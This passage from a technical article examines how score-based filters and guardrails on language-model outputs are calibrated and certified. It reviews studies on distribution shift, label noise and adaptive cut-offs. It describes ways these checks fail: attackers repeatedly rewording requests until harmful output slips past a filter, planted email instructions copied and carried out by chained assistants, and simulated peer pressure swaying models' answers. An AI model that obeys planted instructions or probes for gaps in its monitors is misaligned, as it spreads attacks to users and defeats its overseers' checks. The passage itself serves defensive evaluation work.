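| Clean top | 120 good, then 80 good and 800 bad shuffled | 0.80 | 0% | 121 |
| Mixed top | 200 good and 320 bad shuffled, then 480 bad | 0.80 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Mixed top, better ranking | 200 good and 32 bad shuffled, then 768 bad | 0.98 | 13.8% | 0 |

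Raising the mixed-top checker's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98 greatly reduces its errors, but still no cut-off meets a 5% target. The clean-top checker meets it with an AUROC of 0.80, releasing 121 good answers and about 6 bad ones. The checker with bell-curve scores from the earlier sections, which also has an AUROC of 0.98, releases about 144 good answers at this target.

Which checker is better also depends on the target error rate. If the operator only wanted to discard obvious failures and accepted a 62% error rate among the released answers, the mixed-top checker with an AUROC of 0.80 would release all 200 good answers, while the clean-top checker would release only about 143.

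The mixed-top arrangement is the worst case for a given AUROC. To meet the 5% target, at most 1 in 76 of the bad answers may share the top with the good ones, which makes the AUROC

1 − 1/(2 × 76) = 0.993.

Any score with at least this AUROC has some cut-off that meets the target. Uddin and colleagues prove the bound for scores whose ratio of good to bad never improves as the cut-off falls, but it holds without that assumption. If every cut-off misses the target, g is below 76b everywhere and can't exceed 1, and those two limits keep the AUROC below 0.993. A lower AUROC is compatible with both a useful filter and a useless one. The researchers make the same point about their own data, where routing succeeded on some datasets with AUROCs well below the level that would guarantee it.

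An operator choosing between scores should therefore compare how many good outputs each one releases at the intended target. This comparison needs its own labelled outputs, because choosing a score on the calibration set and then fitting the cut-off on the same labels would favour a score that happened to do well there by chance.

### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no questions about a text by giving a probability. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to detect failures in other language models' outputs, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief or leaking private information. They tested it on 7,193 examples from 44 existing benchmarks. A high score here means a bad output, so the filter would withhold high-scoring outputs.

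In the calibration analysis, the median AUROC was 0.905, but Jev's average probability differed from the true share of failures in a benchmark by a median of 12.5 percentage points. If 30% of the examples were failures, an error that large would put the average at 17.5% or 42.5%. The median calibration error per benchmark was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated score would show an error of about 0.074 by chance on sets this small. Pooling all benchmarks reduced the error to 0.047, because probabilities that were too high on some benchmarks offset those that were too low on others. An operator with a single kind of traffic would not get this offsetting effect.

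Jev's ranking shows which outputs to withhold first, but the operator still needs labels to decide how many to withhold. Guo and colleagues compared cut-offs using F1, which combines the share of flagged outputs that are failures with the share of failures that are flagged. The median F1 was 0.706 with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and 0.793 with a cut-off fitted on ten labelled examples. A method that estimates the failure rate from unlabelled scores gave a lower F1 than the fixed cut-off, at 0.571 to 0.690.

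Ten labels did not help consistently. Most of the benchmarks' labels come from automatic graders that nobody has checked against human labels. On the benchmarks with validated labels, the ten-label cut-off lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels also can't support a strict guarantee. Even if all ten belonged to released outputs and none was bad, the binomial test with δ = 10% would pass only for target rates of bad outputs of 20.6% or more.

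*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the scorer is applied to a kind of data it was not trained on. Its scorers estimate whether a security guardrail (a program that flags harmful requests and attacks) has made the right decision. The study used 13 datasets, holding out each in turn and training on the other 12.

Ranking was only moderately accurate after the change, with average AUROCs from 0.554 to 0.781. Calibration errors ranged from 0.206 to 0.354. The best combination, a fine-tuned Phi-4 model scoring the decisions of GPT-OSS Safeguard, had the highest AUROC and the lowest calibration error, but its probabilities were still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues advise operators to choose cut-offs from observed error rates and not to read the scores as estimates of accuracy.

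The rankings were still useful for filtering. Before filtering, between 33% and 44% of the guardrails' decisions were wrong. Filtering with the best scorer for each guardrail reduced the observed error rate to 10% and kept 23.8% to 36.1% of the decisions. The researchers calculated these figures using the test labels, so a cut-off certified on separate data would keep fewer decisions.

One scorer resembled the mixed-top checker. To protect privacy, it received only a noisy binary code of each text. Its ranking lowered the error rate, averaged over all possible release rates, by 18% to 35% compared with a random order. But at an observed error rate of 10%, it kept less than 2% of two guardrails' decisions and 14.4% of the third's. The comparison with AUROC is imperfect because the study averages AUROC over separate datasets but calculates release rates on all the datasets pooled together.

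Probabilities can also improve without the ranking improving. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) estimates whether a model's final answer to a mathematics problem will be right while the model is still working on it. The paper's simplest method updates a probability from a running confidence score. In all nine main settings, this method improved the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), but in eight of them its AUROC was lower than that of the best comparison method. On problems from the AIME 2025 competition, the Brier score improved by 0.182 while the AUROC was 0.107 lower. The two comparisons use different baselines, so they don't measure an exact trade-off.

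Training for better ranking can improve calibration as a side effect. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They rewarded it for right answers and for being more confident at points in its reasoning that usually lead to a right answer than at points that usually don't. Its overall calibration error was 0.091, compared with 0.130 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and accuracy was nearly the same (61.8% against 62.1%).

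That result doesn't show that ranking alone repairs probabilities. The confidence came from a small network trained directly on how often each point led to a right answer, which is ordinary probability training. The model also had a calibration error of 0.101 before either kind of training, so much of the new reward's advantage came from avoiding the harm that the other training did to calibration. On one of the five mathematics benchmarks, the new reward made calibration worse.

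### How much a better ranking can release

Better ranking does reduce the withholding that Kotte attributes to imperfect ordering. The next table shows how many of the question service's 200 good answers a filter can release when the other 800 are bad, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Good answers released, α = 20% | Good answers released, α = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
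| 0.805 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.809 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 94 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 148 | 82 |
| 0.98 | 182 | 144 |

When ranking improves from 0.90 to 0.98, the filter releases more than five times as many good answers at the 5% target. The share of all answers withheld falls from about 97% to 85%, where the lowest possible share is 78.9%.

A better ranking can also let the operator certify a filter with the same number of labels. Suppose the operator grades 1,000 answers and wants an error rate of at most 20% among released answers, with δ = 10%. With an AUROC of 0.90, one cut-off should release about 56 good answers and 7 bad ones. The binomial test then gives a p-value of 0.047, so the cut-off passes. With an AUROC of 0.805, a cut-off strict enough to reach a 14% error rate releases only about 9 good answers and 1 or 2 bad ones, which is too few to pass. The operator would have to grade many more answers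 or accept a filter that releases nothing.

Kotte tried to improve ranking by combining the available scores in a logistic regression, one for each of 34 pairs of model and dataset. He used half of the calibration data to fit the regression and the other half to set the cut-off. AUROC rose in 23 of the 34 pairs. The average change was 0.004, with a range from −0.154 to 0.062. The largest loss came on a small set of exam questions, where the regression overfitted.

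Each pair had four targets between 5% and 20%, for 136 settings in total. With the fused scores, Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound certified none of these settings, and the betting bound certified 2. With the best single scores and the same reduced calibration data, the three bounds certified 7, 8 and 13 settings, respectively. A single score also certified both of the settings that fusion did, and in those two the fused filter withheld about 1.9 percentage points less.

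This way of combining scores raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average, which is too small a gain to test how much ranking matters for certification. In the bell-curve table, a gain of that size separates the first two rows and adds two good answers at a 20% target and practically none at 5%. If the largest gain in the study, 0.062, were added to an AUROC of 0.805, the number of good answers at the 20% target would rise from 20 to about 62.

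It also doesn't explain why fusion did worse than the single scores when its average AUROC was slightly higher. A probable reason is that most certificates in the full study came from field extraction, where only about 3% of fields were wrong, so the regression had few errors to learn from. The comparison may also favour single scores if a setting counted as certified whenever any of them passed, since that gave them several attempts. Kotte warns that halving the calibration data makes this a conservative test, and that the result doesn't prove fusion can't help.

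His main results include a much larger difference in ranking. On NQ Open, where about 80% of answers were bad, the AUROC averaged 0.583 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.805 for agreement among samples. Neither score yielded a certified cut-off at a 20% target. The bell-curve model predicts the same outcome. With about 2,170 calibration answers and an AUROC of 0.805, a cut-off that reduces the error rate to 14% would release about 20 good answers and 3 bad ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.30. The 0.22 gain in AUROC was therefore not enough to certify a cut-off with that bad rate and number of labels.

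## When calibration data do not match deployment

All the guarantees so far hold only if new outputs resemble the calibration outputs and the calibration labels are correct. In practice, the share of bad outputs can change, the outputs themselves can change, attackers can adapt to the filter, and graders make mistakes. Which guarantee fails depends on which of these problems occurs.

### A change in the bad rate alone

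Suppose the bad rate rises from 20% to 80%, while the score distributions for good and bad answers stay the same. A bound on the fraction of bad outputs that pass the threshold still holds, but the question service's released error rate rises from 1.4% to 18.2%. If a certificate correctly stated before the change that this error rate was at most 5%, it is now wrong.

The joint error rate is the bad rate times the bad-output pass rate, so it quadruples from 1% to 4%. A filter already at a 5% limit on joint error would reach 20%.

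An operator who knows the new bad rate can correct for it by reweighting the old labeled answers. Each bad calibration answer counts 80/20 = 4 times, and each good one counts 20/80 = 1/4. The 10 bad and 720 good answers above the old cut-off become 40 and 180, so the estimated share of bad answers among those that pass is again 18.2%. The operator can repeat the calculation at higher cut-offs to find where this estimate falls to 5%. With the bell-curve scores assumed earlier, that cut-off passes 72% of the good answers and just under 1% of the bad ones.

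The operator can even estimate the new bad rate π′ from ungraded answers. If b and g are the shares of bad and good answers that pass, the release rate is

r = π′b + (1 − π′)g, so π′ = (g − r) / (g − b).

Suppose 90% of good answers and 5% of bad answers pass the threshold. If the release rate falls from 73% to 22%, the estimated share of bad answers, π′, is (0.90 − 0.22) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 80%. With 1,000 ungraded answers and known pass rates, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the pass rates have not changed, so it is wrong if good answers have also started to score lower, which reduces the release rate too. Grading a random sample of new answers avoids this assumption.

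The old data may also contain too few bad answers for a precise correction. If 10 of 200 bad calibration answers passed, a 95% confidence interval for b runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, so the released error rate at the new bad rate could be from about 10% to 29%. Only about two of the 200 would score above the corrected cut-off, so the estimate there is even less certain. For a guarantee, the operator needs upper confidence limits on b and π′ and a lower limit on g, with δ split among the three. Alternatively, the operator can fit the cut-off in advance for the highest bad rate they expect, because with fixed pass rates, a lower bad rate always gives a lower released error rate.

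Some methods move the cut-off without using labels or estimating the bad rate, and they can place it badly. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested fourteen open models that judge whether a request is safe in the situation shown in a photograph. One method they tried sets the cut-off at the average score of the current batch. When half the scenes in one benchmark were unsafe, this method recovered a median of 65.9% of the accuracy the models had lost to a badly placed cut-off. The median fell to 30.8% when one in ten scenes was unsafe.

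The average score lies midway between typical good and bad scores only when the two classes are equally common. In the question service, if half the answers were bad, a cut-off at the average would mean that about 7% of released answers were bad. When 80% of answers are bad, the average moves towards the typical bad score, so the filter passes 28% of the bad answers, and 53% of released answers are bad.

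### A guardrail on new requests

A bound on the pass rate for a class of outputs fails when the outputs in that class change. Xiao (2026) tested this in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* with DonkeyRail, a program that compares an email assistant's reply with the emails the assistant retrieved and raises an alert if they are too similar. Similar text can mean that the assistant is copying a planted instruction, which would then spread to the next assistant that reads the reply. But users also ask for quotations for legitimate reasons.

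Xiao fitted a threshold for each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 192 legitimate replies. He set each threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so that at most three calibration replies would trigger an alert. None did, which means the top four scores were tied. He then collected 192 new legitimate replies from each model on the same four tasks in the same proportions, but with new request wording and a new format for the source emails. This time, 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%) triggered alerts.

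The wording and the format both changed, so the test can't separate their effects. A change in the mix of tasks can't be the cause, so weighting the calibration replies by task would not have helped. Chance could explain Luna's result but not Sol's. The 192 replies in each set came from only 24 request templates, with eight replies each, so Luna's 15 alerts could come from as few as two templates, while Sol's 69 must come from at least nine. If old and new templates were exchangeable, the nine templates with the highest-scoring replies would all be new less than one time in a thousand.

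The fitted threshold also made the guardrail miss nearly all the replies it was meant to catch. Nineteen of Luna's replies passed on a planted instruction that the next two assistants both carried out. DonkeyRail detected 11 of these replies at its default threshold and one at the fitted threshold.

### Models swayed by other models' answers

Scores can change even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, gave multiple-choice questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A conformal rule kept every option whose probability under the model reached a cut-off. They set the cut-off using models answering alone, so that the kept options would include the right one 90% of the time. When they showed the models an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, this rate fell to 73.9%. With a separate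 cut-off for each model, the rate stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B but fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The standard correction for a change in inputs weights each calibration example by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. Here each question is equally common in both, so every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. If the conversation counts as part of the input, suitable weights could exist, but an attacker who writes the conversation can change it after the operator has estimated the weights.

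Hu and Su also tested a system that answers on its own when the rule keeps a single option and otherwise passes the question to a person. Of the questions where the invented conversation turned a right answer into a wrong one, a combination of the four models gave the wrong answer without involving a person on 12.1%, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B did so on 71.4%.

Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored the 90%, and the combined system then answered 3.6% of all questions on its own. Hu and Su compare this with 44.6% for a system under no pressure and conclude that recalibration gives up the autonomy the system was built to provide. But most of the drop came before recalibration, when pressure made the models less certain and reduced the share to 9.2%. Recalibration lowered it by another 5.6 percentage points.

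### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Exchangeability requires a new bad output to be equally likely to take any rank among the bad calibration outputs. An attacker who can see which outputs pass will look for those with high ranks. Suppose someone wants a harmful instruction from a chatbot whose filter passes 5% of harmful outputs. If each rewording of the request gives an independent chance, the bound still holds for each attempt, but the probability that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and 90% after 45.

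Once an attacker finds a prompt wording that gets harmful outputs past the filter, they can reuse or share it, and nearly every harmful output it produces will pass. The bound then fails because these outputs come from a search for high scores and are no longer typical harmful outputs. The operator can add them to the calibration set and refit the cut-off, but the attacker can then search again, so the calibration set always consists of attacks on an earlier version of the filter.

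Attackers can also target specific questions. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who does not know the right answers and applies pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so an operator who monitors the average could easily miss the attack.

### Cut-offs moved to another dataset

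Kotte fitted cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% target for the error rate among released outputs. He compared a fixed cut-off with an adaptive one that changes as feedback arrives. For the name-marking tasks, the bad rate in the table is an average loss.

| Fitted on | Used on | Models | New bad rate | Fixed cut-off missed target | Adaptive cut-off missed target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
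| Names in news | Names in social media | 6 | 40–53% | 5 | 5 |
| Names in news | Names in Wikipedia | 6 | 43–63% | 5 | 5 |
| TriviaQA | NQ Open | 4 | 75–84% | 4 | 4 |

Both methods missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. When they met it, the filter released nothing or almost nothing. The result for fixed cut-offs is less clear than it looks, because Kotte's corrected procedure had certified no cut-off at a 10% target on either source dataset. A filter that followed that procedure would have withheld everything both before and after the transfer.

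### Adjusting the cut-off as feedback arrives

The adaptive method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It moves the cut-off after every output. Let eₜ be 1 if the filter releases output t and it turns out to be bad, and 0 otherwise. For a filter that releases scores at or above λ, the rule is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(eₜ − α),

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01 and α = 5%, each bad released output raises the cut-off by 0.0095, and every other output lowers it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 other outputs to cancel one error. Adding up the steps over T outputs gives

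average of eₜ = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (γT).

The cut-off can't move far outside the range of the scores, so the last term shrinks as T grows, and the average approaches α. This follows from algebra alone, without assuming exchangeability, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the outputs.

But withheld outputs count as 0, so the average of eₜ is the joint error rate, and the released error rate can be far above α. If every output were bad, the rule would keep lowering the cut-off until about one output in twenty passed, and every released output would be bad. The average also covers the whole run, so a long stretch with few errors can offset a short one with many.

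Kotte prints the rule with the sign reversed, as α − eₜ instead of eₜ − α. Since his filter releases outputs that score at or above the cut-off, this would lower the cut-off after an error and release even more outputs. His results suggest that his software used the same reversed sign. On social-media text, the adaptive filter for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model withheld only 1% of outputs, and the released ones had an average loss of 53%. With the correct sign, a step size of 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, the joint error rate would be at most about 30% after 500 outputs, whatever the initial cut-off.

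The 14 misses are therefore weak evidence about the standard method. The correct rule could still have missed the target, because it controls the joint error rate rather than the released error rate. At the bad rates in these transfers, a filter has to withhold at least a third of outputs to meet a 10% target. If it withholds exactly a third, a joint error rate of 10% means a released error rate of 15%.

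### Labels for withheld outputs

Kotte also tested a monitor that receives a label for every output after each decision, including the outputs it withheld. For each cut-off on a list, the monitor keeps an upper confidence limit on the average error of all past outputs that scored at or above it. It releases an output only if the score meets a cut-off whose limit is at or below the target. The limits account for repeated checking, so they hold simultaneously at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

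The monitor did not miss the target on any of the 16 transfers, but this may be mainly because it withheld outputs. Kotte reports release rates of 65% to 97% under easier conditions, such as field extraction with a 10% target and names in news with a 40% target. For a 10% target and δ = 10%, his formula requires at least 116 outputs above a cut-off, with no errors among them, before the monitor can release anything. The correction for testing many cut-offs raises that number further.

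Labels on released outputs alone are not enough to decide whether to lower the cut-off, because they contain no information about the outputs below it. Suppose the filter has raised its cut-off after a run of errors. The outputs just below it may now be 1% bad or 60% bad, and the labels on released outputs would look the same either way. A rule that uses only those labels therefore cannot lower the cut-off in the 1% case without also lowering it in the 60% case. The filter must either keep its cut-off high indefinitely or test outputs of unknown quality by releasing them to users. Labelling withheld outputs measures their quality before any user sees them.

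In his formal argument, Kotte instead imagines an opponent who makes the first released output bad, which immediately puts the released error rate at 100%. No filter that ever releases anything can rule this out if the opponent can change the outputs at will. But the argument applies equally to a filter with labels on every output, so it does not show why the extra labels help.

The guarantee from full labels is also weaker than it may seem, because the monitor limits the average error rate so far, not the chance that the next output is bad. Suppose 10,000 outputs above a cut-off had an error rate of 1%, and then every new output above it is bad. The true average does not reach 5% until about 420 more outputs have been released. The monitor's safety margin would trigger a stop sooner, but only after many bad outputs had been released.

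Grading everything takes a lot of work when most outputs are bad, since the question service withholds 780 of every 1,000 answers. The operator can instead grade a random sample of withheld outputs. If the sample is 5%, counting each graded output as 20 gives an unbiased but noisier estimate of the error rate at lower cut-offs.

### Errors in the labels

Calibration data can also differ from deployment because the labels are wrong. Suppose a judge model grades the service's 1,000 calibration answers, labeling 5% of the 800 bad ones good and all 200 good ones correctly. It then labels 240 answers good, of which 40 are actually bad. Judged by these labels, a filter that released those 240 would seem to make no errors, but one in six of its released answers would be bad. If only 20% of the 1,000 answers were bad, the same judge would label 810 good, and 10 of those (1.2%) would be bad.

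The effect on a fitted threshold depends on which bad answers the judge marks as good. The service's original filter releases 180 good answers and 40 bad ones. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, it marks about two of those 40 as good, and the released error rate appears to be 17.3% instead of 18.2%. But the judge may mark as good the same convincing bad answers that the scorer rates highly. In the worst case, the judge's 40 mistakes are the 40 bad answers that pass the filter, and the released error rate appears to be zero.

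Mislabelling bad answers as good also weakens the rule fitted on bad outputs. To let through at most 5% of bad answers, the operator would place the cut-off at the 38th-highest score among the 760 answers labelled bad. If the 40 bad answers mislabelled as good all score higher, the cut-off is at the 78th-highest score among all bad answers, and about 9.7% of them pass.

A filter becomes too strict when the judge labels good answers as bad. If the judge mislabels a random 5% of all answers, good and bad alike, 9 of the 180 good released answers are labeled bad and 2 of the 40 bad ones are labeled good. The released error rate appears to be 21.4%. A perfect filter would appear to have a 5% error rate, so it would rarely pass a test for a 5% target.

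Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, found the same pattern for conformal selection, the method for choosing outputs from a batch. In one simulation, they tried to select cases with a high true value. When noise raised the recorded calibration values on average, the false discovery rate rose well above its target. When the noise averaged zero, the rate stayed within its target, but the method lost more than 20% of its power to find good cases.

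They also prove that, in the limit of large samples, random label flips make selection conservative for a two-class classifier that is right more than half the time. A service where 80% of answers are bad doesn't meet that condition. But random flips move any error rate towards 50%, so they still make the error rate among released answers look too high as long as the true rate is below 50%.

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, they can undo the effect. Let u be the share of bad answers that the judge calls good, v the share of good answers that it calls bad, and a the apparent released error rate. Then

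true released error rate = (a − v) / (1 − u − v).

For the random 5% errors, this gives (0.214 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 18.2%. The formula assumes that u and v are the same above the cut-off as elsewhere. In the worst case above, u is 5% overall but 100% among the released answers, and the formula returns zero.

Yu and colleagues developed a more general correction called Robust Conformalized Selection. It treats each predicted class separately and uses the noisy labels to estimate the number of false selections. In their experiments, it kept the false discovery rate within its target and often found many more good cases than the uncorrected methods. The method assumes that cases are independent and that each case's features, true label and recorded label come from the same joint distribution. Its guarantee holds only in the limit as the data grow, so it gives no strict protection with a few hundred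 labels.

To find out whether the judge and the scorer miss the same errors, people have to regrade a random sample of answers from above the cut-off. Only 40 in 1,000 answers are both bad and released, so a random sample of all answers would contain few of them. If the cut-off was fixed in advance and people find no errors in a random sample of 45 released answers, the cut-off passes the binomial test for a 5% target at δ = 10%, without any assumption about the judge.
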